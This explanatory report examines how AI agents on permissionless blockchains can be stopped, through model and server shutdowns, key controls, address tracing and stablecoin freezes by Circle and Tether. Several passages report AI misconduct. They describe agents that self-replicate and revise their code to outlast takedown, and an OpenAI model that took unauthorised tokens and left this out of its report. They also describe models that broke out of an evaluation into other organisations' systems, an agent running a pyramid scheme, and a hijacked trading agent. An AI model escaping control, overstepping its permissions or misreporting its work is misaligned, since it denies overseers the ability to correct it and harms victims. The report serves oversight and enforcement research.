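# Disabling AI agents on permissionless blockchains by blacklisting addresses and censoring transactions

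## What it takes to disable an AI agent on a permissionless blockchain

A permissionless blockchain, such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, is a shared ledger that anyone can use and help run without approval. Thousands of computers, called nodes, each hold a copy of the ledger and follow common rules for adding to it, so no single company maintains it. Users have addresses instead of bank accounts. An address is a public identifier computed from a cryptographic key, and whoever holds the matching private key, a long secret number, controls the assets at that address. A person or a program can create an address in a moment without giving a name.

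AI agents are programs that use a large language model to choose actions and other software to carry them out. An on-chain agent is one that can sign blockchain transactions, whether or not a person approves each one. Several companies now sell tools for these agents. Coinbase launched wallets for agents in February 2026, according to *Can You Trust an AI With Your Crypto?*. A month later, Trust Wallet released a kit that lets agents transact on more than 25 blockchains under rules the user sets (OECD, *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions*, 2026). Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, finds that most of the activity is on Ethereum and the networks built on it, and that the agents usually have spending limits and a set of approved actions.

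A bank can freeze the account of a customer who commits fraud and often reverse the payment, but nobody has equivalent control over a permissionless blockchain. People who want to stop an on-chain agent have to go through whoever controls something the agent depends on. The easiest way to find those parties is to follow one transaction from start to finish.

### One transaction, from decision to settlement

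Suppose an agent holds 10,000 USDC, and its model rates ether, Ethereum's own currency, as underpriced. USDC is a dollar stablecoin issued by Circle. A stablecoin is a token meant to hold the value of a currency, usually issued by a company with reserves.

The model runs on ordinary servers. Software around it supplies prices and balances, and the model returns an instruction to swap the USDC for ether. All of this happens off the blockchain. BeInCrypto, a crypto news site, warns people who entrust money to agents that although the trades happen on-chain, the agent relies on off-chain infrastructure it does not control.

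Wallet software then turns the instruction into a transaction. It fills in which program on the blockchain to call, the inputs and the fee, adds a serial number so that nobody can submit the same transaction twice, and signs the transaction with the private key. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, separates delegated execution, where the agent acts within permissions that the account's owner has granted, from autonomous signing, where the agent's own software uses the key. The difference matters greatly to anyone who wants to stop the agent, because a private key is what Algithami calls a bearer asset, and nobody can cancel it the way a web service can cancel credentials it has issued.

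The signed transaction goes to a node, which checks it and passes it on to other nodes. While the transaction waits, it is usually public, and traders watch the queue for orders they can profitably jump ahead of.

Someone must then put the transaction in a block, a batch of transactions added to the ledger. On Ethereum, which uses proof of stake, participants called validators deposit tokens for the right to propose blocks and vote on one another's. Validators usually propose a block assembled by a specialist called a block builder, who bids to have it proposed. The block often reaches the validator through an intermediary called a relay. Before voting, the other validators check that each transaction is valid, which means roughly that the signature is correct, the serial number is the expected one and the sender can pay the fee. The rules don't require any check of who the sender is or whether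 the sender is a person.

Finally, every node executes the transaction, which here calls a decentralised exchange, a set of smart contracts that let users swap tokens without a company holding their funds. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs when a transaction calls it. The exchange's contract takes the agent's USDC into a pool funded by other users and pays out ether. USDC is itself a smart contract, essentially a table of balances, so the exchange has to call Circle's contract to move the coins. That call can fail if Circle has blocked the address.

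If the agent later wants dollars without selling its ether, it can use a lending protocol, which is a set of smart contracts that lend pooled tokens against deposited collateral, without a credit check. If the collateral loses too much value, other users may repay the loan and take the collateral at a discount. An agent that is disabled while it has a loan may therefore lose its collateral because it can't add more.

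### Four acts that go by one name

The bluntest way to disable an agent is to switch off its model or its server. On 12 June 2026 the US government, without having on-chain agents in mind, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that the government was acting because of a method for getting around Fable's safeguards. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The shutdown immediately cut off any trading agent that ran only on Fable, along with a customer base that Anthropic put at hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's other models stayed up, so an agent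 whose software could call one of them could keep running.

Shutting down a server does less collateral damage, provided the agent runs on only one server. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that strong AI systems run across many machines, so no single machine can be shut off to stop them. Some companies therefore target what an agent needs to act. For example, Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the agent's credentials.

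Taking away an agent's keys or its permission to spend leaves the model running but stops it from paying. *AESP* (2026), a proposed wallet design, gives the human owner the master secret and the power to freeze any agent at any time, while the agent can only request signatures. In a wallet from MoonPay and Ledger, the software proposes trades that a person must confirm on a physical device. Other controls include spending caps and circuit breakers that suspend an agent's permissions when it suddenly spends much faster than usual. These controls are easy to use and precise, but someone must set them up before the agent gets access to money. Once an agent has a plain copy of the key, the owner's only remedy is to move the assets to a new address before the agent moves them.

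The issuer of a stablecoin can blacklist the agent's address in the token's contract, which stops the address from moving that token. Ether has no issuer, so nobody can freeze the agent's ether this way.

Refusing transactions means that an application, a block builder, a validator, or in the extreme case the whole network declines to process what the agent has signed. The agent keeps its key and its balance but cannot use its assets through the party that refuses.

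Freezing tokens or refusing transactions from an address leaves the agent running. It can still reason, send messages, spend other tokens, and use any other address whose key it holds. Switching off the agent's server stops the agent but not the smart contracts it has deployed, which run on the blockchain and can keep accepting deposits from anyone who calls them. Stopping a contract that has no built-in way to halt it can take extraordinary measures. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), halting The DAO in 2016 took a contested change to the rules of the entire Ethereum network, even though The DAO was a single contract.

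The four acts can also interfere with each other. Some contracts have a pause function that only the key of the deploying address can trigger. If an operator wipes a server that held the only copy of that key, the agent is gone, but its money is stuck permanently and the contract remains on the blockchain with nobody able to pause it. Whoever shuts an agent down will usually want to get its keys first.

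### The case that such agents are hard to stop

Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* that access to blockchains gives agents ways to do harm that access to ordinary money does not. They trace this to four properties.

Sovereignty here means the absence of a middleman. Banks identify their customers and block suspicious payments, and governments enforce rules through the banks. Halting transactions on a blockchain would require controlling a majority of the nodes. Immutability means that the nodes do not erase transactions they have accepted. An agent named Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000, and no institution could reverse the payment. Pseudonymity means that an address has no name attached and does not show whether a person or a machine is behind it. Trustless payment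 means that a smart contract pays automatically once its conditions hold, so people can work for an agent they have no reason to trust, or without knowing that they are dealing with an agent.

Marino and Juels derive three kinds of harm from these properties: Autonomy, Anonymity and Automaticity. In their running example, an operator tells an agent to grow its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Autonomy means that nobody can remove the contract, which may keep attracting victims even after the agent has gone inactive. Anonymity means that investigators struggle to trace the contract to the agent that wrote it, and so cannot stop the agent from writing more. Automaticity arises when the agent uses the proceeds to post a bounty for a crime, with payment guaranteed by code.

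They also concede that authorities can often act where crypto is exchanged for bank money, or where a company stores users' keys. Stablecoin contracts allow freezing, and the public record sometimes lets investigators identify who is behind an address. Ethereum has rolled back its history at least once, and some contracts contain escape hatches. Marino and Juels accept that every such gap makes the harms milder, and their own proposals rely on these gaps: limits on funding and spending, wallets that need a human co-signature, kill switches in the contracts, and evidence of human approval before a platform lets an unusual payment through.

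The typical AI agent's working capital is money that a company can freeze. Wu finds that the stablecoin USDC is the dominant medium of exchange among agents, since software that pays for services needs predictable prices. Marino and Juels state that accounts generally cannot be frozen, which is true of ether and bitcoin, but their concession about stablecoins seems more important than they suggest. They answer that money launderers still like stablecoins despite the freezes, so the freezes must have limits. How tight those limits are would have to be measured.

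Marino and Juels acknowledge that critics might also call these old blockchain crimes with a new perpetrator. They reply that agents operate at scale, make errors, and pick up intermediate goals that nobody gave them. The objection is useful for the narrower question of how to stop an agent, because if the crimes are the same, freezes and blacklists should affect agents in much the same way as they have affected human thieves. The main differences are that police cannot arrest an agent and that an agent normally has an off switch.

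### What a wallet adds, and what it doesn't

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) center their reply on that off switch in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group with members at several universities. Juels co-wrote the pessimistic paper and is one of the survey's two editors, so the survey is more a change of emphasis than a disagreement.

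The survey lists as a common misconception the idea that a crypto wallet lets an agent earn, spend and survive on its own. Allen and colleagues distinguish intelligence autonomy, the ability to act on one's own perception and learning rather than a fixed script, from execution autonomy, which is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Modern agents have a lot of intelligence autonomy. Smart contracts have execution autonomy, but an agent on somebody's server does not, because the administrator can turn the server off. A wallet provides neither kind, only automated payments that a person doesn't have to approve one by one, which conventional payment companies can also offer. According to Allen and colleagues, the blockchain itself adds a payment system that treats an agent's transactions the same as a person's.

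Experience mostly supports them. Wu reports that an outage at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 took down Coinbase, Robinhood and several other crypto platforms within minutes, while neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum went down in any cloud outage that year. An agent hosted on such a cloud is exposed to the same outages as the platforms. The trading agent aixbt lost 55.5 ether, then worth about $100,000. Marino and Juels attribute the loss to an injected command that fooled the agent, but its team, according to Protos' *'AI' crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, blamed an intruder who had got into a dashboard and queued two replies there. If the team is right, whoever had access to that dashboard could direct the agent's money, so the agent was never independent.

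An off switch only helps if somebody knows there is a reason to use it. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, an OpenAI research model needed test tokens for a training task in June 2026, took them from a wallet it had no permission to use, and left this out of its report. The tokens came from a test network and had no monetary value. OpenAI could have stopped the model at any time, but it did not know it had a reason to until it noticed what had happened three months later.

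### Agents with no administrator to call

The reply also assumes an administrator who can be found and is willing to act. Allen and colleagues recognize this elsewhere in the survey, where they describe "unstoppable autonomous agents" that nobody can shut down, either because someone deployed them to persist or because they escaped their confines and copied themselves. How to detect and stop such agents on infrastructure where no single party has the authority to intervene is a research question they leave open.

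An agent can lack an administrator because its owner has died or lost interest. In other cases, an off switch may exist but nobody can tell who controls it, as with the agents Wu points to that have anonymous developers and run on decentralised infrastructure.

The technical route relies on trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read their contents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes agents that generate their keys inside such an area, so nobody, including the deployer, can extract the keys or sign in the agent's place. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) adds a market where anyone, even a smart contract, can buy computing power without an account or any company's consent.

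Both papers are speculative design about agents that outlive their owners, and both overstate how hard these agents would be to stop. Sealing an agent's key inside a machine protects the key from theft, but whoever owns the machine can still unplug it, even without being able to read its contents. To survive this, the agent must already have a copy elsewhere or a way to start one, and the money to pay for it.

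Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, build their account around this requirement. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that gets and allocates the resources for its own operation and needs no ongoing human participation, and they sort agents into four levels by what it takes to stop them:

- At Level 1 a human sponsor pays for everything, and ending the process or revoking the credentials ends the agent.
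- At Level 2 the agent's expected revenue covers its costs for inference, tools, cloud computing, transaction fees and failed attempts. It still sits on one host, and shutting down that host stops it however much money it has.
- At Level 3 the agent rents new machines and restarts itself on them. It persists as long as new copies come online faster than others can take them down, which Qu and colleagues write as λ_spawn > λ_takedown.
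- At Level 4 it also revises its own code and tactics when platforms act against it, so a countermeasure that works today may not work next month.

Money matters more at each higher level. A Level 1 agent with frozen funds keeps running because its sponsor pays for the server. A Level 3 agent has to pay for each copy, so if it cannot spend, λ_spawn falls to zero. Freezing funds or refusing payments can therefore slowly shut down agents that fund themselves, which are also the agents that a quick shutdown is least likely to stop. Qu and colleagues partly recognize this. They write that crypto wallets cannot be disabled at the protocol level, but a few pages later they propose that the law attach obligations to an agent's assets, for example through an ability to freeze or seize its funds. These positions are consistent only where the agent's money consists of tokens with an issuer or has to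 pass through someone who can refuse it.

As of April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no fully self-sovereign agent. The obstacles they named were long-run reliability, safe self-modification and earning a steady income. Their evidence on income came from a 2025 benchmark, which is a poor guide to current models. Partial examples are easy to find. Truth Terminal is a chatbot with a social media account and a crypto wallet, and the meme token in that wallet rose above $1 million in value. Spore.fun runs agents in trusted execution environments, where they compete and reproduce. Qu and colleagues observe that most such projects depend on a single source of income, typically issuing meme coins, and that one platform policy change could end it. Wang, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, lists an open-source program called Automaton that has self-replication built in.

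Decentralised hosting networks have fewer active devices than they advertise. Wu found that io.net, one such network, lists 327,000 registered devices, of which about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. This shortage does little to help anyone trying to disable an agent, because the agent's own software needs very little hardware. But it affects whether the agent can run a strong model on the network or must keep calling one that a company controls.

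The hardest step for an agent is copying itself to new machines unaided. Allen and colleagues cite experiments in which models created live copies of themselves on the same computer. In others, models completed many of the steps needed to spread to outside providers but not the whole sequence, and identity checks were a particular obstacle. The second finding may be out of date, because a model that can break into a machine does not need to pass an identity check to rent one. OpenAI has described an incident in which several of its models, working under reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity evaluation, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and got into other organisations' systems, though they did not establish themselves there.

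### Who can act, and on what

Most on-chain agents today have an owner, a commercial host and a model provider, and the quickest way to disable those agents is to use the measures in the upper rows of the table. The measures in the lower rows matter when the people listed in the upper rows are unknown, unwilling to act or unaware of the problem.

| Who acts | On what | What keeps running | Who else feels it |
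|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Access to the model | Deployed contracts; the agent too, if it can call another model | Every customer of that model, unless the provider can single out the agent |
| Server or cloud host | The machine the agent runs on | Deployed contracts; copies on other machines | Other programs on the same machine or account |
| Owner or wallet provider | The signing key or spending permission | The model; deployed contracts | Hardly anyone besides the owner |
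| Stablecoin issuer | That issuer's tokens at an address | The agent; its other assets | Other people with money at the same address, if it belongs to a shared contract |
| Exchanges and custodial wallets | Conversion into bank money; accounts they hold | The agent and its on-chain activity | Customers whose funds the company flags by mistake |
| Operators of trading and lending applications | Requests from listed addresses | The agent; its business with other applications | Users whom the list catches wrongly |
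| Individual builders, relays and validators | What goes into the blocks they handle | The agent; transactions that others include later | People who trade with a listed address and have to wait |
| A chain's developers and validators together | The rules on which transactions are valid | The agent; its assets on other chains | Every user of the chain |

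## Finding out which addresses an agent controls

Stablecoin issuers that freeze tokens and validators that refuse transactions both work from lists of addresses, so someone has to identify the addresses an agent controls before either can blacklist it. Blockchain data is of little help, since addresses carry no names and one agent can have many.

The agent's operator may have registered it publicly, and a company that holds the agent's keys or trading account may have records. Otherwise, investigators can trace money to the agent or look for signs in an address's activity that an agent controls it. Registrations and company records are the most reliable sources, but they mostly cover agents whose operators aren't trying to hide anything.

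### Public registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents, live on Ethereum since 29 January 2026. Its designers wanted to help agents find each other and decide whom to deal with, so any use for enforcement is a by-product. Registering an agent creates a unique token, and whoever holds the token owns the agent's entry. The token points to a file that describes the agent and lists the web addresses where others can reach it.

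The entry also names a payout address, which is initially the owner's address (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*). To change it, the owner must supply a signature made with the new address's key, which prevents people from claiming a stranger's wallet. The registry clears the payout address if the token is transferred.

The signature is good evidence that whoever holds the key agreed to the link. But the agent may also trade from addresses that the entry doesn't list, and according to Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard, an agent registered on one chain can still transact on others.

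Most registry entries don't lead to a working service. Xiong and colleagues collected all of the more than 170,000 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file with at least one live service. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created almost half of the entries. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 entries on 26 chains by 3 August. Its figure for Base is about 10,000 lower than the one from May, so estimates of the registry's size differ between studies.

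Jin and colleagues also tested how often the registry leads to wallets that are in use. They sampled 746 entries that offer tools to other agents and looked up the wallet for each, using the owner's address where the agent had none of its own. This gave 605 distinct wallets, of which 445 had sent at least one successful transaction since January. About 15% of the 87,359 transactions were trades on decentralised exchanges and 0.4% were calls to lending protocols. Jin and colleagues could not classify 52% of them.

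So the registry can sometimes connect a named agent to a wallet that trades, but registration is voluntary, and someone running a fraud has little reason to register. ERC-8004 also stores ratings that other users give an agent. Xiong and colleagues found that fabricating or destroying a reputation costs less than six cents at the median, so even terrible ratings are very weak grounds for a freeze.

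*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends a fuller identity record for each agent, linking its operator, service endpoint, model or software version, wallet authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. The operator and endpoint would be the most useful entries for someone trying to stop an agent, because they may lead to a way to shut it down.

### Records that companies hold

Exchanges and wallet companies often have information that the registry lacks. A company that stores its customers' keys knows which addresses it opened for each customer. Some exchanges hand over customer information when a government requests it, as Marino and Juels note.

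Some agents don't need an address of their own. In April 2026 the US exchange Gemini began letting customers connect models such as ChatGPT and Claude to their trading accounts, according to the OECD's *Gemini Launches AI-Driven Agentic Trading on Crypto Exchange* (2026). Gemini can suspend these accounts without tracing anything on a blockchain.

These records cover only the company's own customers, and the customer they identify may not be the one deciding on the trades. An operator who runs open-source wallet software on a private server leaves no such records, so investigators have to start from the public ledger.

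### Tracing the money

Every transfer on a public blockchain is visible, so investigators can see who first funded an address and where its money went. They group addresses that share a source of funds into clusters. Ling, Zhou and colleagues did this in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) for x402, a standard that lets software pay for a web service in stablecoins each time it makes a request. They examined 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million in total, made on Base over 280 days. About 64% of the payments stayed within a cluster of linked addresses. Another 21% went from an address back to itself, either directly or in a closed loop.

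Tracing can therefore reveal a structure that no single payment shows. It doesn't prove that one party controls the whole cluster, and Ling and colleagues don't claim that it does. Companies that provide wallets for agents commonly top up all their customers' wallets from a single treasury, which produces the same pattern as a fraudster funding many wallets. Freezing a whole cluster could lock up the money of all of a wallet company's customers.

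The sender of a transaction can also be the wrong target. In x402, an intermediary called a facilitator submits the payment and covers the fee. Ling and colleagues counted 129 facilitator addresses acting for 491,587 payers, and had to identify the real payer from the signed authorization inside each transaction. Blacklisting a facilitator's address would disrupt its other customers without freezing the agent's money.

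### Telling agents from scripts and people

Round-the-clock activity, regular timing and large numbers of tiny payments can distinguish software from people, but they are much worse at distinguishing an AI agent from an ordinary script. Ling and colleagues note that genuine agent payments are automated and frequent, and that many are for the same tiny amount because the service charges a fixed price. Perfectly regular timing suggests a simple script, though an agent that runs on a schedule would look the same.

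Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, tried to estimate the agents' share anyway. Hodge works for TRM Labs, which sells blockchain tracing services. Hodge started with $52.7 million of x402 payments on three chains and removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. A permissive test, which counted payers as agents if their payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size, put the agents' share at 7.5%. A strict test, which also required activity over several months and either an ERC-8004 entry or payments to more than one seller, put it at 0.6%.

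Even the upper figure may be too low. Hodge assumes that a true agent shops around and so pays varying prices, and admits that this misclassifies agents that keep buying one service as scripts. Ling and colleagues regard repeated identical payments as normal for agents. Nothing on the blockchain shows which interpretation is right. Allen and colleagues find that AI tools for analyzing blockchain activity work best in controlled settings with ample training data, and both conditions are missing here.

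An agent's addresses may be hard to find even when a project advertises the agent. For *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) began with more than 1,900 crypto projects tagged as AI, of which 1,035 qualified as trading or investment agents. They picked ten for close study, favouring large projects while covering different strategies and degrees of openness.

Only three of the ten actively traded pooled money. Two followed passive strategies, such as moving deposits between places that pay interest, and five gave advice or simulated trades. Four of the ten had public wallet addresses, but Yu and colleagues could not verify for any of them whether software had made the trades on its own or a person had signed them. They also interviewed core contributors to two popular frameworks for building agents, ElizaOS and Virtuals Protocol. More than 17,000 agents had launched on Virtuals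 by September 2025, but its team said most were basic connections to outside services and few could execute advanced strategies.

The evidence on autonomy comes from ten hand-picked projects and two sets of interviews, so the finding is narrower than the figure of 1,900 makes it sound. Yu and colleagues don't claim that the ten are representative. The study period ended in November 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, so more agents probably trade on their own now.

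It is still hard to check whether an agent controls an address, because a transaction signed by a better model looks like any other. A wallet that a project calls an agent may have a person behind it, and a wallet with no label may belong to an agent. Yu and colleagues suggest signed logs that link each decision to a trade, or running the agent in a trusted execution environment. Either method could help an honest operator prove that an agent is autonomous, but it would not identify an agent whose operator does not take part.

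### How much a flag is worth

Even a very good detector would produce mostly false alarms if harmful agents are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a blockchain has 1,000,000 active addresses, 1,000 of which belong to harmful agents. A detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 950 addresses that belong to harmful agents and 9,990 that don't.

| | Addresses | Flagged |
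|---|---|---|
| Belong to harmful agents | 1,000 | 950 |
| All others | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, about 9%, are correct. A company that froze every flagged address would block more than ten innocent addresses for each harmful one and still miss 50 harmful ones. Catching all 1,000 harmful addresses would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1%.

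The example assumes a more accurate detector than Hodge's results support, since his two tests disagree widely. Growth in ordinary agent trading could make detection even less useful for finding harmful agents. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) quotes Alex Svanevik, who runs the analytics company Nansen, as predicting that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028. If he is right, a detector that recognizes agents would flag much of the market, and a flag would be almost no evidence of harm.

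A second test can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 900 harmful addresses and 100 innocent ones flagged, so about 90% of the flags would be right. Two detectors that both look for automated behaviour would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second test should use a different kind of evidence.

Before an issuer freezes an address, an investigator would need evidence linking it to a specific harm, such as funds traced to it from a theft or a scam contract. Tying that harm to a particular agent takes further evidence, such as a wallet company's records or server logs that show the agent signing with the address's private key. The investigator would also have to check whose money is at the address, since it could be an exchange's account or a contract that thousands of people use. The issuer could reasonably require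 less evidence for a brief hold that it can lift after a review than for an indefinite freeze.

### Why the list has to keep growing

The owner of an address can have others and move assets between them. Suppose investigators correctly link an address holding 10,000 USDC to a harmful agent. If the issuer blacklists the address while the coins are there, the agent cannot move them. If the coins have already moved, blacklisting the old address blocks only USDC that remains there or is sent there later.

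Somebody then has to trace the coins to the next address and decide whether the agent controls it too. It might belong to a merchant who sold the agent something and knows nothing about the theft. Automatically blacklisting every address that receives the money would also blacklist innocent recipients, but checking each address takes time. A court order that names addresses also has to be updated when the coins move, and a sanctions filter that loads new entries late will let through transactions involving listed addresses until it loads them.

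A blacklist therefore covers the assets investigators have found so far. It is most useful against an agent that keeps much of its money in a few known places, and least useful against one that holds little and keeps earning more.

### Special rules for agents

Marino and Juels advise researchers who propose spending limits and co-signatures to apply them only to AI agents. They think this will be critical for winning over blockchain users. That seems right, since people who chose to hold their own keys are unlikely to accept a co-signer to guard against someone else's software.

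Blockchain addresses are pseudonymous, which makes it hard to tell whether a person or a machine controls one. Marino and Juels propose monitoring the accounts of known agents and searching other activity for signs of agents. Monitoring known accounts is feasible, but measurements by Hodge and by Ling and colleagues suggest that searching other activity will be unreliable for now.

The advice works best for controls set up before the agent has any money. A company that sells wallets for agents already knows that agents will use them, so it can attach a spending limit without detecting anything. A stablecoin issuer or a validator sees only addresses, and could rarely act if it first had to prove that an AI was behind one.

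For those outsiders, a rule about conduct makes more sense than a rule about agents. An issuer can freeze stolen coins without determining whether a person, a script or a language model moved them. The answer matters more to the police, who need to know whether to look for a suspect, a server, or both.

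## Freezing an agent's stablecoins through the issuer

Once investigators have linked an address to a harmful agent, they can ask the issuer of any stablecoin held there to freeze those coins. Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC make up over 80% of all stablecoins by value, according to *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026). Each company controls the contract that records who owns its token, so it can stop an address from spending the token without having the address's private key.

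### From a request to a failed transfer

A freeze often starts when a victim reports a theft to the police, who then contact the issuer. BlockSec's *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk and Treasury Security Management Whitepaper* (2026) lists other triggers, including a new entry on the US Treasury's OFAC sanctions list and money traced to fraud, hacking or terrorist financing.

If the issuer agrees to act, it sends a transaction that calls a function in the token's contract to mark the address as blacklisted. On 9 November 2026, for example, Tether blacklisted five Ethereum addresses holding about 24.35 million USDT, all in the same block, according to EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026).

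Once the issuer freezes an address, any transaction that would move the token out of it fails. The freeze covers the whole balance, since neither contract can freeze only part of it. An agent that keeps stolen coins and honest earnings at one address therefore loses the use of both.

Blacklisting also works when someone else submits the agent's payments, as facilitators do in x402. The current USDC contract lets a blacklisted address give others permission to spend its coins, but Circle notes in its documentation that the permission is useless because the coins still cannot move.

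### What the two contracts allow

| | USDC | USDT |
|---|---|---|
| Approval needed on Ethereum | One transaction from Circle's "blacklister" address | Confirmation by several signatories at Tether |
| Can a frozen address send the token? | No | No |
| Can it receive the token? | No | Yes |
| Can the issuer lift the freeze? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the issuer destroy the frozen balance? | No | Yes |

*The Tether Freeze Regime*, a study by the blockchain data company Bitquery, describes Tether's power to freeze coins as controlled by a single key. Wu and colleagues found that on Ethereum, a wallet that needs several signatures controls this power. The extra signatures make it harder for one employee to misuse the power, but they also slow down freezes.

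A frozen address can still receive USDT but not USDC, which affects what happens when a frozen agent trades. If the agent tries to sell ether for USDC, the exchange's contract cannot deliver the USDC, so the trade fails and the agent keeps its ether, minus a fee. If it sells ether for USDT, the trade succeeds, but the agent cannot spend the USDT. An agent that doesn't check for a freeze could convert all its ether into USDT it can't spend. People make similar mistakes. Bitquery counted $918 million of USDT paid into addresses that Tether had already frozen.

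On Ethereum and Tron, another blockchain where USDT is popular, Tether can also take frozen money away permanently by destroying the tokens and issuing new ones. Its chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, told The Block that the company cannot move tokens from one address to another. BlockSec's *USDT Freeze 2026* (2026) explains that new tokens on Ethereum first go to the contract's owner, and a separate transaction then sends them to the victim or the police. Tether had destroyed the balances of 2,434 of the 11,045 addresses in Bitquery's count. The dollars behind the destroyed tokens remain in Tether's reserves, so it can issue replacements without raising new money.

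Circle's contract lets minters burn only tokens they own. According to ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, Circle has told a Wisconsin court that it therefore cannot invalidate a thief's coins and reissue them. Joshua Cooper-Duckett, a tracing expert, told ICIJ that Circle could simply update its code, and Circle's own documentation confirms that it can upgrade the contract. Circle also said it had reached a general agreement with federal prosecutors to leave some coins frozen forever and issue new ones to the victims, which would have much the same effect as destroying the frozen coins.

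The administrator of USD1, another stablecoin, can move tokens directly out of a frozen address. Someone with that power moved about $27.8 million on 1 December 2026, according to Coin Insider's *$27.82M in Frozen USD1 Linked to Binance Hack Moves*.

Freezing an agent's stablecoins is enough to stop it from spending them. Destroying the tokens helps victims get their money back, but makes a mistaken freeze much harder to undo. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, warns holders that once Tether has destroyed their tokens, their only remedy is a claim.

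### When the issuers agree to act

Circle's written policy is not to block addresses, with two exceptions. It will consider blocking an address if not doing so would threaten the security of USDC, for instance after someone steals a key that can create USDC. It will also block an address to comply with a law or a legal order from an authority with jurisdiction over Circle. If an order covers an address that pools many customers' money, Circle reserves the right to object.

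Circle's *USDC Terms* reserve a broader right to block addresses that Circle decides, "in its sole discretion", may be associated with illegal activity. In practice, Circle seems to follow the narrower policy. It wrote in *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026) that it freezes USDC only when an appropriate authority legally compels it to.

Tether's terms let it freeze tokens whenever the law requires it or Tether considers it prudent, and the company grants some police requests without a court order. In August 2022, after OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where coins came from, Tether declined to freeze the service's addresses. It said that no US agency had asked it to act and that OFAC had not indicated that issuers were expected to freeze such addresses. In December 2023, however, it began freezing sanctioned addresses voluntarily, as Blockworks' *16 months later, Tether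 finally bends to OFAC* reports. By August 2026 Tether had frozen all 180 of the OFAC-listed addresses that Bitquery checked.

Sanctions explain only a small share of blacklisted addresses. Wu and colleagues studied 2,113 frozen addresses on Ethereum, after removing shared services and freezes that the issuer had reversed. They could match 41 to OFAC's public sanctions list and another 139 to court records. Police may have privately requested many of the other freezes, but outsiders can't check.

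These policies matter more for AI agents than the contracts do. An owner who has lost control of an agent, or a researcher who sees one behaving dangerously, would not meet either of Circle's conditions without a legal order. Tether could choose to act on a warning. But Wu found in *Where AI meets blockchain* that agents mostly use USDC, so Circle, the issuer with the most control over their money, waits for legal orders.

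### What a frozen agent loses

A freeze affects only one issuer's token at one address, not the agent's ether, bitcoin or other tokens. According to the legal guide *Seizure of Frozen USDT for Forfeiture*, a frozen address on Tron can still send Tron's own coin. Similarly, a frozen address on Ethereum can still send ether.

Suppose an agent has 8,000 USDC and $2,000 worth of ether at one address, and pays 40 USDC a day for computing. Freezing the USDC immediately locks up 80% of its money. If its host accepts only USDC, the agent shuts down when its prepaid time runs out. If the host also accepts ether, the agent can run for about 50 more days at current prices, or longer if it keeps earning.

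The freeze also limits what the agent can trade. Many pools on decentralised exchanges pair a token with a stablecoin, and the agent can no longer pay USDC into these pools or take it out. It can still swap ether for tokens that the freeze doesn't cover. If it owes USDC to a lending protocol, it cannot repay the loan from the frozen address, so it may also lose its unfrozen collateral.

Once the agent has deposited its coins in a shared pool, they belong to the pool's address. The issuer could blacklist that address, but as *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021) observes, this would affect every user of the pool, including those whose coins had no link to a crime. Circle's right to object to orders on pooled addresses is meant for this kind of case.

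### How much issuers have frozen

Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT in total and works with more than 360 law enforcement agencies in 73 countries, according to The Paypers. The total includes over 1.5 billion from the Binance theft of October 2026. In April 2026, Tether reported $4.4 billion frozen, 340 agencies and 65 countries.

Tether's total is believable. Bitquery counted freezes directly from the blockchains and found that the frozen addresses had held $5.85 billion by 12 August 2026. Adding the Binance money brings that slightly above Tether's total.

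Tether has returned about 1.2 billion USDT, about 17% of what it has frozen, to victims and law enforcement by issuing new tokens. The share is about 22% without the Binance money, which Tether had only just frozen. Some of the unreturned money belongs to sanctioned governments and groups, so there may be no victim to repay.

Circle has frozen far less. A blockchain researcher cited by ICIJ counted at least 119 million frozen USDC in early 2026. The company then froze $823 million after the Binance theft, according to Chowdhary's *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (2026).

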